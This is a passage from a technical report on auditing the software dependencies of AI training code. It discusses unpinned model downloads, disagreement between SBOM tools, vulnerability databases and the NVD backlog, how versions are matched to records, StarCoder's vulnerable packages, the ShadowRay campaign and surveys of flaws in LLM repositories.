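Package lists also leave out the datasets and starting weights that training code downloads while it runs. As with reused model names, the files a name refers to can change unless the code specifies a commit.

In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel measured how often developers call Hugging Face's libraries without fixing a revision. They screened the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub, found 1,668 that used the libraries, and searched for these calls with static analysis.

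| Rating | Repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,618 | 97.0% |
| Partially safe | 48 | 2.9% |
| Safe | 2 | 0.1% |

Hinds and Kammel report that 99% of the repositories have the problem, which fits the table only if the figure includes the partially safe ones. They count a call as safe only if it gives the full identifier of a commit. They treat a branch name or a tag such as v1.0.0 as unsafe because the owner can later point either one to different files.

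The study does not show that anyone received a malicious model, and its sample includes programs that only use models as well as those that train them. But only 2 of the 1,668 repositories were safe, which suggests that an investigator should expect to find training code that downloads files without fixing their version. The investigator may still be able to tell from the training machine which files a run used, because Hugging Face's library stores downloaded files in folders named after their commits.

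### How far automatic tools agree

Investigators with many repositories to scan normally use an SBOM generator, which builds an inventory from the dependency files and lockfiles it finds. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) found that two popular generators, Trivy and Syft, kept only the direct dependencies with an exact version in requirements.txt files. They might therefore list only opencv-python for the labelling project, since the other two lines in its requirements.txt don't specify an exact version.

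Other generators handle the same file differently, so their lists often have little in common. Wang and colleagues ran six of them on 3,287 GitHub repositories in C/C++, Java and Python. For the Python projects, average agreement between pairs of tools on which packages were present was 10.09% in October 2024 and 8.42% a year later, with new versions of the tools. The old and new versions of the same tool agreed on only 46.96% of Python packages on average.

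*Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement between two of the tools. The researchers tested four generators on 10,000 popular repositories, 1,000 of them in Python. Of all the Python packages that either GitHub's generator or Microsoft's listed, 57.9% were on both lists. Wang and colleagues found 8.55% for a similar pair. Part of the gap may come from the calculation, since Bhuiyan and colleagues pooled the packages from all projects, so the projects with the longest lists can dominate the result.

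Tools can agree on a list that is wrong, so both teams also compared the tools' output with reference lists for a smaller set of Python projects. Precision is the share of packages in a tool's output that are on the reference list, and recall is the share of packages on the reference list that the tool found.

| Study | Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 100 projects | GitHub's data, through gh-sbom | 73.84% | 58.50% |
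| Wang and colleagues, 100 projects | Microsoft SBOM Tool | 14.50% | 24.38% |
| Wang and colleagues, 100 projects | Syft | 17.69% | 12.39% |
| Bhuiyan and colleagues, 200 projects | Microsoft SBOM Tool | 44.4% | 66.4% |

GitHub's data ranked best in the first study, although gh-sbom produced a valid result for only 36 of the 100 projects. In the second study, Microsoft's tool scored higher than GitHub's on both measures. It would be hard to recommend either tool on this evidence.

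The two teams also seem to disagree about what counts as a correct version. In Wang and colleagues' reference list, 74.4% of the packages had no declared version, and a tool scored a point for those only if it left the version blank. Bhuiyan and colleagues credit Microsoft's tool with working out versions that developers had not declared. By their standard, Microsoft's tool got 69.8% of versions right and GitHub's got 21.6%.

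Leaving a version blank avoids a guess, but an upstream scanner then has nothing to compare with the affected versions in a vulnerability record. The scanner can compare a version that the tool worked out, but that version may be the one current on the day of the scan. Wang and colleagues warn that some generators, including cdxgen, query package managers or even try to install the software, and so print exact versions that the developers never chose. An upstream scanner should mark each version as recorded, resolved for a given date, or unknown.

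Better generators would solve only part of the problem, because the information they need is often missing from the repository. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined 9,575 entries for Python packages that had no version in GitHub's SBOMs. In 62.26% of cases, the developers had listed the package in requirements.txt without a version, and in the rest the package wasn't in that file at all. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of JavaScript and Rust projects, found that generators disagreed more or produced an empty SBOM when a project had no lockfile.

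### The size of a complete list

The labelling tool has ten Python packages. At the other extreme, Cesarano and Monperrus, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, measured a set of 48 open-source AI projects in April 2026. To choose the projects, they listed the jobs that AI software has to do, from collecting data to serving a finished model, and used a language model to find candidates for each job. They kept only those with first-hand evidence of use in production, such as an engineering blog from an AI laboratory.

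They then resolved each project's dependencies with the usual package manager for its programming language.

| Measurement | Total |
|---|---|
| Projects | 48 |
| Direct dependencies | 4,664 |
| Transitive packages | 11,508 |
| Lines of code in the 48 projects | 82.6 million |
| Lines of code in the transitive packages | 309 million |

The code totals about 392 million lines. The projects that developers deliberately chose contain 82.6 million lines, and the packages that came along with them contain nearly four times as many. General infrastructure, such as software for running containers and collecting logs, accounts for 51 million of the lines in the chosen projects.

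No single model depends on all of this software. The 48 projects include serving software, which is outside an upstream scan, and a developer would rarely use all of them. Cesarano and Monperrus also chose the versions for their measurement, so the list does not describe any particular training run. In other respects the count is too low, because it leaves out graphics-card drivers and includes only direct dependencies for projects in C and C++.

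## Matching packages against public vulnerability records

With a list of packages and versions, an investigator can start looking for reported flaws. StarCoder is a useful example because its developers wrote down exact versions. It is a language model for programming that BigCode, a research project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released in May 2023. The requirements.txt file in its GitHub repository includes these two lines:

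```
tqdm==4.65.0
transformers==4.28.1
```

The tqdm package draws progress bars, and transformers loads and trains language models. The repository holds code for fine-tuning and running StarCoder. BigCode used other code for the original pretraining, so a scan of this repository doesn't cover that code.

### From a report to a record

OSV's *CVE-2024-34062* describes a flaw in tqdm, which users can run as a command. The affected versions passed some of the command's options to `eval`, a Python function that executes text as code. Anyone who controlled those options could make tqdm run code of their choice. The record calls the flaw "only locally exploitable", so an attacker would already need some access to the machine.

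CVE numbers come from several hundred organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities. Many are software companies that number flaws in their own products, while GitHub numbers flaws in many open-source projects. GitHub reserved a number for the tqdm flaw on 30 April 2024 and published the record on 3 May, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2024-34062 (GCVE-0-2024-34062)* (2024). GitHub's advisory database listed the flaw later that day under the identifier GHSA-g7vv-2v7x-gj9p, as CIRCL's *ghsa-g7vv-2v7x-gj9p* (2024) shows. By then tqdm's developers had released a fix in version 4.66.3.

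Other databases copy the CVE record or link to it, and add information of their own.

| Database | Run by | Identifier | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Vulnerability Database (NVD) | NIST, the US standards agency | CVE | Severity scores and lists of affected products |
| GitHub Advisory Database | GitHub | GHSA | Package names and version ranges, which staff review |
| Python advisory database | PyPA | PYSEC | Package names and version ranges for PyPI |
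| OSV | Google | Each source's own | One format and one search service for many databases |
| EU Vulnerability Database | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | EUVD | Information on exploitation and advisories from national response teams |

The EU database opened in May 2025. It reduces Europe's reliance on American services, which became a pressing concern that spring when the contract for running the CVE programme nearly ended. It is less useful for an upstream scan than GitHub's database or OSV because it identifies software by vendor and product rather than by package name.

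OSV imports GitHub's advisory on the tqdm flaw and also generates a record directly from the public CVE list. Neither route depends on the NVD, which matters more than it used to.

### The NVD's backlog

According to Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, the NVD copies a new CVE record within about an hour. Analysts then add severity scores and affected versions, a step NIST calls enrichment. The analysts fell behind in early 2024 and have not caught up.

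NIST (2026) reports that vulnerability submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the backlog kept growing. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes NIST computer scientist Harold Booth, who told a conference in April 2026, "Our ability to keep up is just not there."

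On 15 April 2026, NIST gave up trying to enrich every record. Its priorities now include critical software and flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, CISA's list of flaws that attackers are using, according to SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software*. The NVD still lists records outside its priority groups, but with no date for enrichment. NIST also made these changes:

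- It moved all backlogged records from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.
- It no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the organisation that issued the CVE number has supplied one.
- It reanalyses a modified record only if it knows that the change materially affects the details it added.

Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, but an investigator with thousands of packages could hardly rely on that. Much of the software in a training environment probably falls outside the priority groups. For example, tqdm, which displays progress bars, is not critical software in any ordinary sense, though Ecosyste.ms, a public index of open-source packages, lists 126.7 million downloads of it in a month. A scanner that relies on the NVD's product lists will therefore fail to match a growing number of records to any package.

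In August 2026, NIST asked for ideas on automating the database, due by 13 October. The April rules are meant to keep the service running while NIST develops a replacement process.

### The rise in reports

The number of new CVE records grew much faster in 2026 than forecasters expected. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) reports that in the middle of the year, a forecasting team at FIRST, an association of security response teams, expected roughly 66,000 CVEs for the whole year. CISA had already counted more than 67,000 by mid-September, according to *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026).

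Abdullahi (2026) reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the total had passed 100,000 by 18 November. Reaching that total from CISA's figure in about nine weeks would require some 16,000 new records a month. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google's researchers counted 10,740 disclosures in August, up from 5,045 in January. Either publication sped up sharply in the autumn, or CISA's figure and the November total count different things.

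Much of the early growth in CVEs came from changes in record-keeping. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, found that GitHub issued 4,313 CVEs in the first four months of 2026, up from 785 in the same months of 2025. This increase accounted for more than half of the overall growth. GitHub had enlarged its team and was assigning CVE numbers to older advisories that previously had only a GHSA number. AI-found flaws made up less than 1% of all new CVEs.

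*Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 flaws of high or critical severity in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. The rise followed Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's models search widely used software for flaws, though the timing alone does not prove that AI caused it. Gamblin gives direct evidence from one project, Mozilla's Firefox browser. Anthropic's models found 22 flaws that Mozilla fixed in version 148 and 271 that it fixed in version 150.

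Mozilla's 271 flaws were old and had not been reported. If AI tools keep searching old code, a model's list of matches will keep growing even after its training code stops changing. An upstream scan should record the date of the database it used, because the same list of packages can give a different result a month later.

AI also produces bad reports. Participants in a July 2026 forum held by the CVE Program (2026) complained of duplicates, false positives and invented findings. Some invented findings enter the databases. According to *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026), the security company JFrog found that AI had made up 54 of 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository, and that these had reached the NVD. A scanner would report a match with one of these fake CVEs as if it were a real flaw.

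### The matching algorithm

A scanner that uses package names matches each package in five steps.

1. **Normalise the name.** Python's package index ignores capital letters and treats hyphens, underscores and full stops as equivalent. The scanner converts the name to lower case and replaces each run of these characters with one hyphen, so `Huggingface_Hub` becomes `huggingface-hub`. It then fetches every record for that name on PyPI. It has to specify PyPI because other package indexes may have an unrelated package with the same name.

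2. **Order the versions.** The scanner compares the parts of a version as numbers. Alphabetical order would put tqdm 4.10.0 before 4.4.0, although it is the later release. Python's rules also cover pre-releases: 4.66.3rc1, a release candidate, would come before 4.66.3.

3. **Test the version against the record's events.** An "introduced" event gives the first affected version and a "fixed" event gives the first version without the flaw. A version *v* is affected if introduced ≤ *v* < fixed. If "introduced" is 0, the range starts with the first release. If there is no end point, the scanner treats every later version as affected.

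4. **Merge aliases.** Records of the same flaw usually list each other's identifiers. The scanner groups them so that the user sees one flaw instead of three.

5. **Report.** The result gives the package, its version, the identifiers and, if there is one, the version that fixes the flaw.

A record may need several pairs of events because developers often maintain more than one series of releases. Suppose a flaw entered a package in version 1.0 and the developers fixed it in 1.4.2, but they repeated the mistake in 2.0 and fixed it in 2.1.3. Version 1.5 is safe, but the newer 2.0.5 is affected. A scanner that checked only for versions below 2.1.3 would wrongly flag version 1.5.

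OSV records can also list affected versions individually. A version matches if it is on that list or inside one of the ranges.

### Two packages from StarCoder

The name tqdm needs no normalising. According to Ecosyste.ms, GitHub's advisory covers versions from 4.4.0 up to, but not including, 4.66.3. StarCoder's tqdm version, 4.65.0, is in that range, so it matches the advisory.

The scanner then merges the GitHub number with CVE-2024-34062. If it also reads records from Chainguard, a company that publishes container images, it can add a third identifier, *CGA-wprj-p696-fg4q*, whose record lists both of the other numbers as aliases. The merged records still have different severity scores. Chainguard gives 3.9 out of 10, which is low, while OSV gives 4.8, which is medium.

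The record that OSV generated from the CVE list identifies tqdm by its Git repository and gives the affected range in commits, from the start of the project to the commit that fixed the flaw. A scanner that searches for the PyPI package will find GitHub's advisory, and one that has only a commit can use the generated record. The commit range helps when a developer has copied tqdm's source code into another project.

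The transformers 4.28.1 package has many more matches. GitHub's database lists at least these five, none with a lower limit on the affected versions.

| Record | Flaw | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-2800 | Creates a temporary file insecurely | 4.30.0 |
| CVE-2023-6730 | Can run code hidden in a file it loads | 4.36.0 |
| CVE-2023-7018 | Can run code hidden in a file it loads | 4.36.0 |
| CVE-2024-3568 | Can run code hidden in a checkpoint it loads | 4.38.0 |
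| CVE-2024-12720 | Certain text makes one tokenizer extremely slow | 4.48.0 |

Version 4.28.1 is earlier than all the fixed versions, so the algorithm reports all five records. A scan on the day BigCode released StarCoder would have missed these and the tqdm record, because none of them existed yet.

One of the five matches is wrong. CVE-2024-12720 concerns the tokenizer for Nougat, a model that reads scientific papers. Meta published Nougat in August 2023, four months after transformers 4.28.1 came out, so that version cannot contain the vulnerable code. The algorithm worked correctly, but the record lacks an "introduced" version, which would have excluded releases from before Nougat.

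### Matching on NVD product names

The NVD identifies software in a different way, with a naming system called Common Platform Enumeration (CPE). These two lines identify the same version of transformers, first as a CPE name and then as a package URL, a newer format based on package indexes:

```
cpe:2.3:a:huggingface:transformers:4.28.1:*:*:*:*:*:*:*
pkg:pypi/transformers@4.28.1
```

A scanner can build the package URL from StarCoder's requirements.txt, because the file lists PyPI packages. The CPE name also requires a vendor, which the file doesn't give. The scanner has to guess the vendor from the package's metadata or look it up in a table. If it guesses `hugging_face`, it will miss records that use `huggingface`. If it ignores the vendor and searches for any product called "transformers", it may report flaws in unrelated software.

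CPE was designed for commercial products and operating systems, where the vendor is usually obvious, and it remains useful for software that no package index covers. But matching by CPE depends heavily on NIST's analysts to add product lists to CVE records. A record without a product list matches nothing, so the scanner can report no vulnerabilities for a package with a published flaw.

Tom Alrich, who leads an OWASP group on package URLs, told Starks that "a huge and growing percentage" of new CVE records have no machine-readable software identifier. He gave no figure, and he has an obvious interest in promoting package URLs as the alternative. But Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat similarly said at the CVE Program's forum that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers lead to false positives, which people have to check by hand. For Python packages, GitHub's database and OSV are clearly the better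 starting point.

### Errors in the records

**Wrong or missing ranges.** Databases differ on which versions of tqdm are affected. GitLab and GitHub start the range at 4.4.0, but Snyk's *Injection Affecting tqdm package, versions [,4.66.3)* (2024) includes every version before 4.66.3. This doesn't affect StarCoder, but a project with tqdm 4.3.0 would match Snyk's record and not GitLab's.

A range that starts too early produces false matches like the one for Nougat. It is still a reasonable choice for a database editor who hasn't had time to find out when the flaw appeared, because a false match wastes an hour of someone's time and a missed flaw may do much more harm. The problem affects upstream scans more than ordinary scans because upstream scans look at old versions, which are the ones a missing lower limit is most likely to flag wrongly.

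**Flaws fixed without a record.** Developers sometimes fix a flaw without reporting it, or without realising it affected security. The older versions stay vulnerable, but a scanner has no record to match them against. Nobody can count these cases directly, but two of Gamblin's figures suggest gaps are common. GitHub issued thousands of CVE numbers partly because many of its advisories had none. A scanner that read only CVE records would have missed those flaws. VulnCheck, a company that assigns CVE numbers to flaws nobody else has claimed, issued 837 in the first four months of 2026, compared with 26 a year earlier.

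AI tools have also made ownership harder to sort out. Daniel Larson of CISA told the forum that these tools find flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should issue a vulnerability number.

Scanners can miss published vulnerabilities in forks and repackaged copies of a package. BigCode pretrained StarCoder with its own fork of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's code for training large language models. Nvidia has since published CVE records for Megatron-LM, but their affected version ranges follow Nvidia's release numbers, so a scanner will not connect them to BigCode's fork. An investigator would have to find the commit that fixed each flaw and check whether the fork contains the same faulty code.

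Repackaging causes a milder form of the problem. Chainguard distributes tqdm as py3-tqdm and lists 4.66.4-r0 as the fixed version. A scanner examining a Chainguard image has to use Chainguard's names and version numbers or translate them.

### A disputed record and the ShadowRay attacks

Developers sometimes deny that a reported behaviour is a flaw. The best-known case in AI involves Ray, an open-source system from the company Anyscale that runs Python programs, including training runs, across many machines. Ray accepts jobs over a network, and a job can contain any code. The versions at issue didn't require a password to submit one.

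Security researchers reported CVE-2023-48022, a flaw in Ray, in 2023, along with four other flaws. Anyscale fixed the other four but disputed this one. It argued that Ray is meant to run its users' code, and that the documentation includes instructions to keep Ray inside a controlled network. The CVE record includes Anyscale's objection. The flaw's severity score is 9.8 out of 10.

Many users had put Ray on the open internet anyway. In March 2024, the security company Oligo disclosed that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray clusters since at least September 2023, and named the campaign ShadowRay. The attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and gained access to passwords, cloud accounts and models. In November 2025, Oligo reported a second campaign in which attackers exploited the same flaw and used compromised clusters to attack others.

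Oligo also reported that many scanners had not flagged the flaw because of the dispute. Oligo sells a product that watches running software, so it had a reason to stress the failings of scanners that don't. But the record was difficult to use even for a scanner that included it:

- The description names only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. A scanner that took this literally would pass version 2.7.0, which came out between them and worked in the same way.
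- Anyscale did not regard the behaviour as a flaw, so the record had no fixed version to recommend.
- The danger depended on whether outsiders could reach the cluster. Two teams with the same version of Ray could face completely different risks, and no version range can express that.

Anyscale's position is a defensible description of how Ray was designed, but it was a poor reason for a scanner to leave out the record. A scanner should report disputed records and label them as disputed. Ray often runs on the machines that hold a model's weights during training, so an investigator who finds it in a model's dependencies would want to know who could reach the cluster.

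### What the common scanners read

The scanners differ in the files they accept and the records they consult.

| Scanner | Developer | Main inputs | Records for Python packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSV-Scanner | Google | Lockfiles, requirements files, SBOMs, container images | OSV |
| Trivy | Aqua Security | Container images, folders, Git repositories, SBOMs | Its own compiled database, which includes GitHub's advisories |
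| Grype | Anchore | Container images, folders, SBOMs | Its own compiled database, which includes GitHub's advisories and the NVD |
| pip-audit | PyPA | Installed Python packages, requirements files, project folders | PyPI's service, which draws on the Python advisory database; OSV as an option |
| Dependabot | GitHub | Dependency files and lockfiles in a GitHub repository | GitHub's reviewed advisories |

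All five can read StarCoder's two exact versions. Several of them reporting the same flaw is weaker confirmation than it seems, because much of their information comes from the same GitHub advisories, so a mistake such as the missing lower limit for Nougat can appear in all five.

Dependabot and GitHub's SBOM generator cover only the current main branch, but OSV-Scanner and Trivy can scan a copy of the repository at any commit, including old ones, without the owner's cooperation. Trivy and Grype also check the system packages in a container image against the Linux distributors' own advisories.

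When given a requirements file, pip-audit normally uses pip to resolve the transitive dependencies, and for StarCoder pip may select current versions of them. A user can turn off this resolution, but pip-audit then checks only the packages listed in the file. Running pip-audit in the original environment is much better if that environment still exists.

Grype can also match on CPE names, but it doesn't for Python packages by default. Turning this on may find flaws that have no GitHub advisory, but it will also produce false matches from guessed vendor names.

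### A year of advisories on language-model software

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) searched GitHub's database for vulnerabilities in software connected with large language models (LLMs). Using terms such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "vllm", it found 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 162 concerned packages on PyPI, and GitHub rated 100 of the 162 as high or critical in severity.

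The advisories covered 133 packages, which the researchers sorted by hand.

| Type of package | Packages | Advisories | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for running or coordinating LLMs | 84 | 226 | vllm, ollama, langchain |
| General, but common in LLM systems | 16 | 34 | keras, milvus |
| Unrelated to LLMs | 33 | 35 | wasmtime, directus |

They had to do this by hand because GitHub's records have no field for whether a flaw involves a language model. Without that field, flaws in AI software are harder to count, since a keyword search returns irrelevant packages and misses advisories that don't use the expected words. An upstream scanner isn't affected because it starts with a package name.

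The most common weakness was code injection (CWE-94), with 24 cases, followed by command injection (CWE-77) and unsafe deserialization (CWE-502), with 22 each. Injection flaws let an attacker's text run as code or as a system command. Deserialization rebuilds an object from a file or message, and it is unsafe if the data can make the program run code. The deserialization cases are the most relevant to training, because training code routinely loads datasets and saved weights.

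Shifat and colleagues conclude that LLM software has the same kinds of weakness as other software. Their evidence is limited because the people who write advisories choose from an existing catalogue of weaknesses, so they would probably file a new kind of mistake under the closest old label.

Two of the researchers classified a random sample of 100 advisories using OWASP's list of ten risks for LLM applications, to look for patterns that the CWE labels miss. They assigned more than one of these risks to 37 advisories.

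| OWASP risk | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency (the model can do too much) | 20 |
| Prompt injection (text that manipulates the model) | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption of resources | 17 |
| Improper handling of the model's output | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Weaknesses in vector search | 1 |

In ten cases, prompt injection occurred together with excessive agency. In one of them, an attacker's prompt could influence the input to a tool, which passed it to a component that executed commands. The advisory format records the command injection but has no structured way to record the model's role in it.

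Most of these risks arise when people use a model, so the study is a better guide to serving and agent software than to training code. The supply-chain category includes flaws in any dependency of an LLM system, so its 44 cases are not a count of attacks on how models were made. Poisoning is more relevant to an upstream scan, but most of the seven poisoning cases involved software that retrieves documents for a finished model.

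The researchers also found that 30 of the 162 PyPI advisories had no fix available when they collected the data. A scanner will keep matching every new release of those packages until someone fixes the flaw and updates the record.

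## What surveys of model-building repositories have found

In the largest survey of the code behind AI models, Lazarine and colleagues at Indiana University collected models and repositories from February 2023 to January 2024 and checked the code with static analysers. They did not match any packages against vulnerability records. Other studies have since done so, but for far fewer models.

### The Indiana University surveys

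The work began in 2023 with a smaller study, *Assessing the Vulnerabilities of the Open-Source Artificial Intelligence (AI) Landscape*, in which Kathikar, Nair and colleagues scanned 29,168 GitHub repositories. Of these, 111 came from Hugging Face's own GitHub account, though only 45 of them contain source code. Another 28,067 were forks of those repositories, and the other 990 came from a GitHub search for "huggingface".

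The later survey kept these repositories and added two groups. Lazarine and colleagues read the model cards of 373,634 models, more than half of those on Hugging Face at the time, and followed the GitHub links to 6,554 repositories. They found another 3,393 repositories by going through 9,422 AI papers from 2021 and 2022.

| Source of the repositories | Repositories | All warnings | High-severity warnings | High-severity warnings per repository |
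|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 3,393 | 324,695 | 47,842 | 14 |
| Links in model cards | 6,554 | 510,346 | 32,640 | 5 |
| Hugging Face's own account | 111 | 1,915 | 689 | 6 |
| Forks of Hugging Face's repositories | 28,067 | 5,834,884 | 537,815 | 19 |
| GitHub search | 990 | 79,899 | 5,987 | 6 |
| Total | 39,115 | 6,751,739 | 624,973 | 16 |

The last column follows from the survey's totals. The paper's text gives 12 high-severity warnings per fork, which doesn't match its table.

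The three static analysers were Bandit for Python, Flawfinder for C and C++, and Semgrep for many languages. They rated 83% of the 6.75 million warnings as low severity.

About 86% of the warnings came from forks of Hugging Face's repositories. A new fork of the transformers library contains every line that triggers a warning in the original, and many such forks have probably never been used to train a model. The counts for the forks, the originals and the search results are identical to those in the 2023 study, so 88% of the later survey's warnings were already in the earlier one.

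The scans of the original repositories and their forks evidently weren't comparable. The 111 originals had 130 low-severity warnings in total. If every fork had contained all 130, the forks would have had about 3.6 million, but the survey counted 4.8 million, so copying alone does not explain the number. Kathikar and colleagues also found 516 warnings about pickle in transformers. A fresh fork should have about as many, yet the highest count they give for any fork is 26.

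### What the warnings were about

The most common warning in the 2023 study, with 667,977 cases, concerned pickle. The warning is reasonable when a script loads a file from an untrusted source, but training scripts often use pickle only to save their progress and reload it later. A static analyser usually can't determine where the file will come from.

The second most common warning, with 254,604 cases, was about code that doesn't let PyTorch pin memory automatically. Pinning keeps data at a fixed place in the computer's main memory so that a graphics card can copy it faster. Kathikar and colleagues describe it as a way to keep unauthorised people out of the memory, but it doesn't control who can read the data. These warnings were therefore mostly about good programming practice.

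Only the 6,554 repositories linked from model cards resemble the input to an upstream scan. They had 510,346 warnings, 90% of them low severity.

It is unclear how many models those repositories belong to. Lazarine and colleagues report 241,403 linked models, or 11% of their collection, but that number would be 65%. The first digit is probably a mistake, since 41,403 would be 11%. However, their counts for four groups of models add up to 47,406, or nearly 13%, possibly because some models had more than one link. The 2023 study found links for 9% of its models, so a figure near 11% is much more believable than 65%.

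If about 41,000 models had links, each repository was linked to more than six models on average. Many of the links probably led to a general library or a shared training toolkit, and the survey did not check whether a model was trained with the code in its linked repository.

Lazarine and colleagues suggest that code from research papers may be less secure than code linked from models, because it had 14 high-severity warnings per repository, compared with five. This is weak evidence, since they didn't adjust for project size or programming language. Flawfinder has many more lines to flag in a large C++ research project than in a short Python script that calls a library.

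Static analysis has also flagged many potential vulnerabilities in the code packaged with models. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) found that only 2–4% of models on Hugging Face and two similar sites need custom code, but these account for about 45,000 repositories with code that runs when someone loads the model. Unsafe deserialization and injection were widespread in that code, though the paper acknowledges that its findings may not always be exploitable. Because the study examined model artifacts, it provides little information about the machines that trained the models.

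### Package matches for 52 language models

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, came much closer to an upstream scan. They searched GitHub for the code of 72 language models named in an earlier review of research papers. They also added seven popular models the review had missed, such as ChatGLM and Qwen, which brought the total to 52 models with public repositories. They left out most of Hugging Face because its models usually have no accessible source code.

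The researchers made two measurements, which are easy to confuse. For the first, they collected the import statements in all 52 repositories and identified 482 packages, including 94 that come with Python. They checked the names against Python's documentation and a package catalogue, which should have caught some mismatches between import names and package names. They then looked up the packages in the security company Snyk's database and found 890 flaws.

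Those 890 flaws include flaws in versions that none of the 52 projects used, so the total is not a count of flaws in the projects. A single import of TensorFlow, Google's library for training models, adds every flaw ever reported in TensorFlow.

The second measurement does use version numbers. Liu and colleagues found a requirements.txt or setup.py file in 33 of the repositories and compared each requirement with the affected versions. In 25 of the 33 (75.8%), at least one requirement allowed a vulnerable version. Elsewhere the paper lists 30 repositories with dependency files, without explaining the difference.

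| Type of requirement | Share that allowed a vulnerable version |
|---|---|
| Exact version | 19.8% |
| Range of versions | 28.5% |
| All requirements | 23.2% |

StarCoder, one of the 25, required `transformers==4.28.1`. The researchers would still have counted it if the requirement had been `transformers>=4.28.1`, because they counted a range if any version in it was vulnerable. But a new installation would normally get the newest suitable version, which might have none of the flaws in 4.28.1. The figure for exact versions is therefore better evidence of what developers actually ran than the figure for ranges, which shows how many projects could have installed a vulnerable version.

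The 75.8% figure is high partly because a single match is enough to count a project. The average dependency file had about 12 entries. If each entry independently had a 23.2% chance of allowing a vulnerable version, about 96% of files with 12 entries would have at least one such entry. The actual share is lower, presumably because some files are short and the matches cluster in certain projects.

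Many of the matches involved the transformers package. Of 22 requirements for transformers, 18 allowed a vulnerable version. If Snyk's records lack lower limits on affected versions, as GitHub's record of the Nougat flaw does, some of the individual matches may be false.

In other respects the study probably missed flaws, because the researchers didn't report vulnerable versions among transitive dependencies and had no record of what was installed on the training machines. They acknowledge that a project may never call the vulnerable part of a package, and they describe their results as potential exposure.

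### A few packages with most of the flaws

TensorFlow, Django and Ansible accounted for 632 of the 890 flaws, or 71%. Of the three, only TensorFlow is AI software. Django is a framework for building websites, and Ansible configures servers.

This concentration distorts the trend over time. Liu and colleagues found that newly disclosed flaws peaked at 239 in 2021, but 200 of those were in TensorFlow, leaving only 39 elsewhere. A reader who saw only the totals might conclude that language-model software became much less safe in 2021 and then improved.

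The number of flaws in a package is also a poor guide to how many projects it affects. In the 52 repositories, Liu and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between how often projects used a package and how many flaws it had. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) traced the flaws in a set of machine-learning repositories to 227 dependencies, among which the image library Pillow stood out for affecting eleven repositories. An investigator who wants to protect many projects would do better to start with a package like Pillow than with one that has hundreds of flaws but few users.

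Of the 890 flaws, the largest group, with 262, allowed denial of service, in which an attacker makes a program crash or stop responding. Only 29 allowed an attacker to run arbitrary code, but nine of those were rated critical, the highest severity.

### The years before a flaw has a record

Liu and colleagues also measured how long flaws existed before anyone disclosed them, counting from the release of the first affected version to the day the flaw appeared in Snyk's database. The median was 56.2 months, or about four years and eight months.

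If a package gained a flaw in January 2022, the flaw's record would appear in September 2026, assuming the median delay. A developer who trained a model in 2023 and scanned every package that day would have missed the flaw, as would anyone who repeated the scan in 2025. A clean scan soon after training is therefore weak evidence that the packages were sound.

The true delay may be shorter than 56.2 months. If a record lists no earliest affected version, this method dates the flaw to the package's first release, even if the faulty code was added years later. TensorFlow also affects the median more than any other package because it has so many of the flaws. But the calculation can't include undiscovered flaws, some of which may be very old.

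A fix usually exists by the time a flaw is made public. Developers fixed 68.9% of the flaws before disclosure and another 28% afterwards, with a median wait of 25 days for the later fixes. The remaining 3.1% had no fix.

Few model developers seem to have installed the fixes. Liu and colleagues searched the 52 repositories for merged changes that dealt with security flaws and found them in only nine. Of the 100 changes they found, 79 updated a package to a newer version. Half of these updates came within 11 days of the fixed version's release, though one took 502 days.

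These updates protect people who run the code later, but they cannot change a finished training run. The 43 repositories without such updates may include projects that developers stopped maintaining after releasing the model.

### How flaws spread between packages

Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, mapped the dependencies between packages related to language models. They collected 54,393 candidates from PyPI and npm, the main index for JavaScript packages. They used a language model to classify each package as relevant or not from its description, and people reviewed the uncertain cases, which left 13,486 packages.

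The researchers then collected 180 flaws in those packages, 148 of them from huntr, a site that pays people to find flaws in AI software. For each flaw, they counted the packages that depended on the vulnerable one, then the packages that depended on those, and so on.

| Distance from the vulnerable package | Mean packages affected | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 8.3 | 3 | 59 |
| 2 steps | 142.1 | 5 | 1,043 |
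| 3 steps | 237.8 | 31 | 580 |
| 4 steps | 54.1 | 82 | 82 |
| 5 steps | 13 | 17 | 17 |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the means, which make it look as if a typical flaw spreads to hundreds of packages. The medians are much smaller in the first two steps, at three packages and then five. A few flaws in very popular packages raise the means. At four steps the median and maximum are both 82, so at least half of the cases had that count, probably because they spread through the same popular package.

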